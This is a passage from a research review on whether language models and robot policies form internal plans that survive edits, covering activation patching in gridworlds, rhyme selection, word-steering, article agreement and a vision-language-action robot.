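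They also tried activation patching with pairs of grids in which the goal or the agent was in a different place. Patching any one of three layers changed none of the model's moves in 456 runs. Patching every layer at once did change its moves when they patched either the text of the grid or the last position before the answer. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it doesn't isolate a representation of the goal. Even a successful edit at one layer would have changed the model's belief about where the goal or the agent was, since the instruction to reach the goal square stayed the same.

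### New endings for a sentence

Some experiments on rhyming couplets come closer to measuring whether planning survives an edit. A language model can select a rhyme before it writes the second line. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that patching in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme can make the second line end with that rhyme instead. In Gemma-3-27B, the effective position for patching moves from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it stays at the last word. This too resembles a change of belief, because the model still aims for a rhyme, but for a first line that ended differently.

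If a network can still plan after being given a new word to end on, it should change the earlier words to lead up to that word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this by strengthening features that promote a chosen word. Larger models were more likely to produce the word and to adapt the text before it, but their text was no more coherent than smaller models' text. It is unclear whether these features reflect planning or only promote common phrases that end in the word.

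*What's the plan?* (2026) looked for a smaller adjustment in 23 models. It steered them to answer a question with a different noun, then checked whether the article before the noun also changed, such as from "a" to "an". The article varied with the new noun, which is evidence that the models had prepared for it. In some settings, though, steering produced the noun much less often than questions that naturally led to it. In these experiments, the steps before a target adapt to a new target, as they should if planning is intact. But the target is a single word, and the edits do not replace whatever leads the model to answer questions or write in rhyme.

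### A robot that follows an edited plan

*Reasoning as a Distribution* (2026) measures a robot's choice of target separately from its skill. The system is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements, with an explicit plan added in between. When the researchers gave it conflicting signals about which cube to pick up, the plan determined its choice in all 240 trials. A version steered through language grasped cubes more reliably (50% success compared with 33%) but hardly responded to attempts to change its target.

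So a robot can be good at grasping and bad at following a new target, or the reverse. But the comparison is between two different systems, so it doesn't show whether editing the plan made the first robot worse at grasping. The plan also records a decision the system has already made. As with Bush and colleagues' edits to the Sokoban network, replacing the plan changes what the system does next but doesn't show that anyone could replace the preferences that produce its plans.
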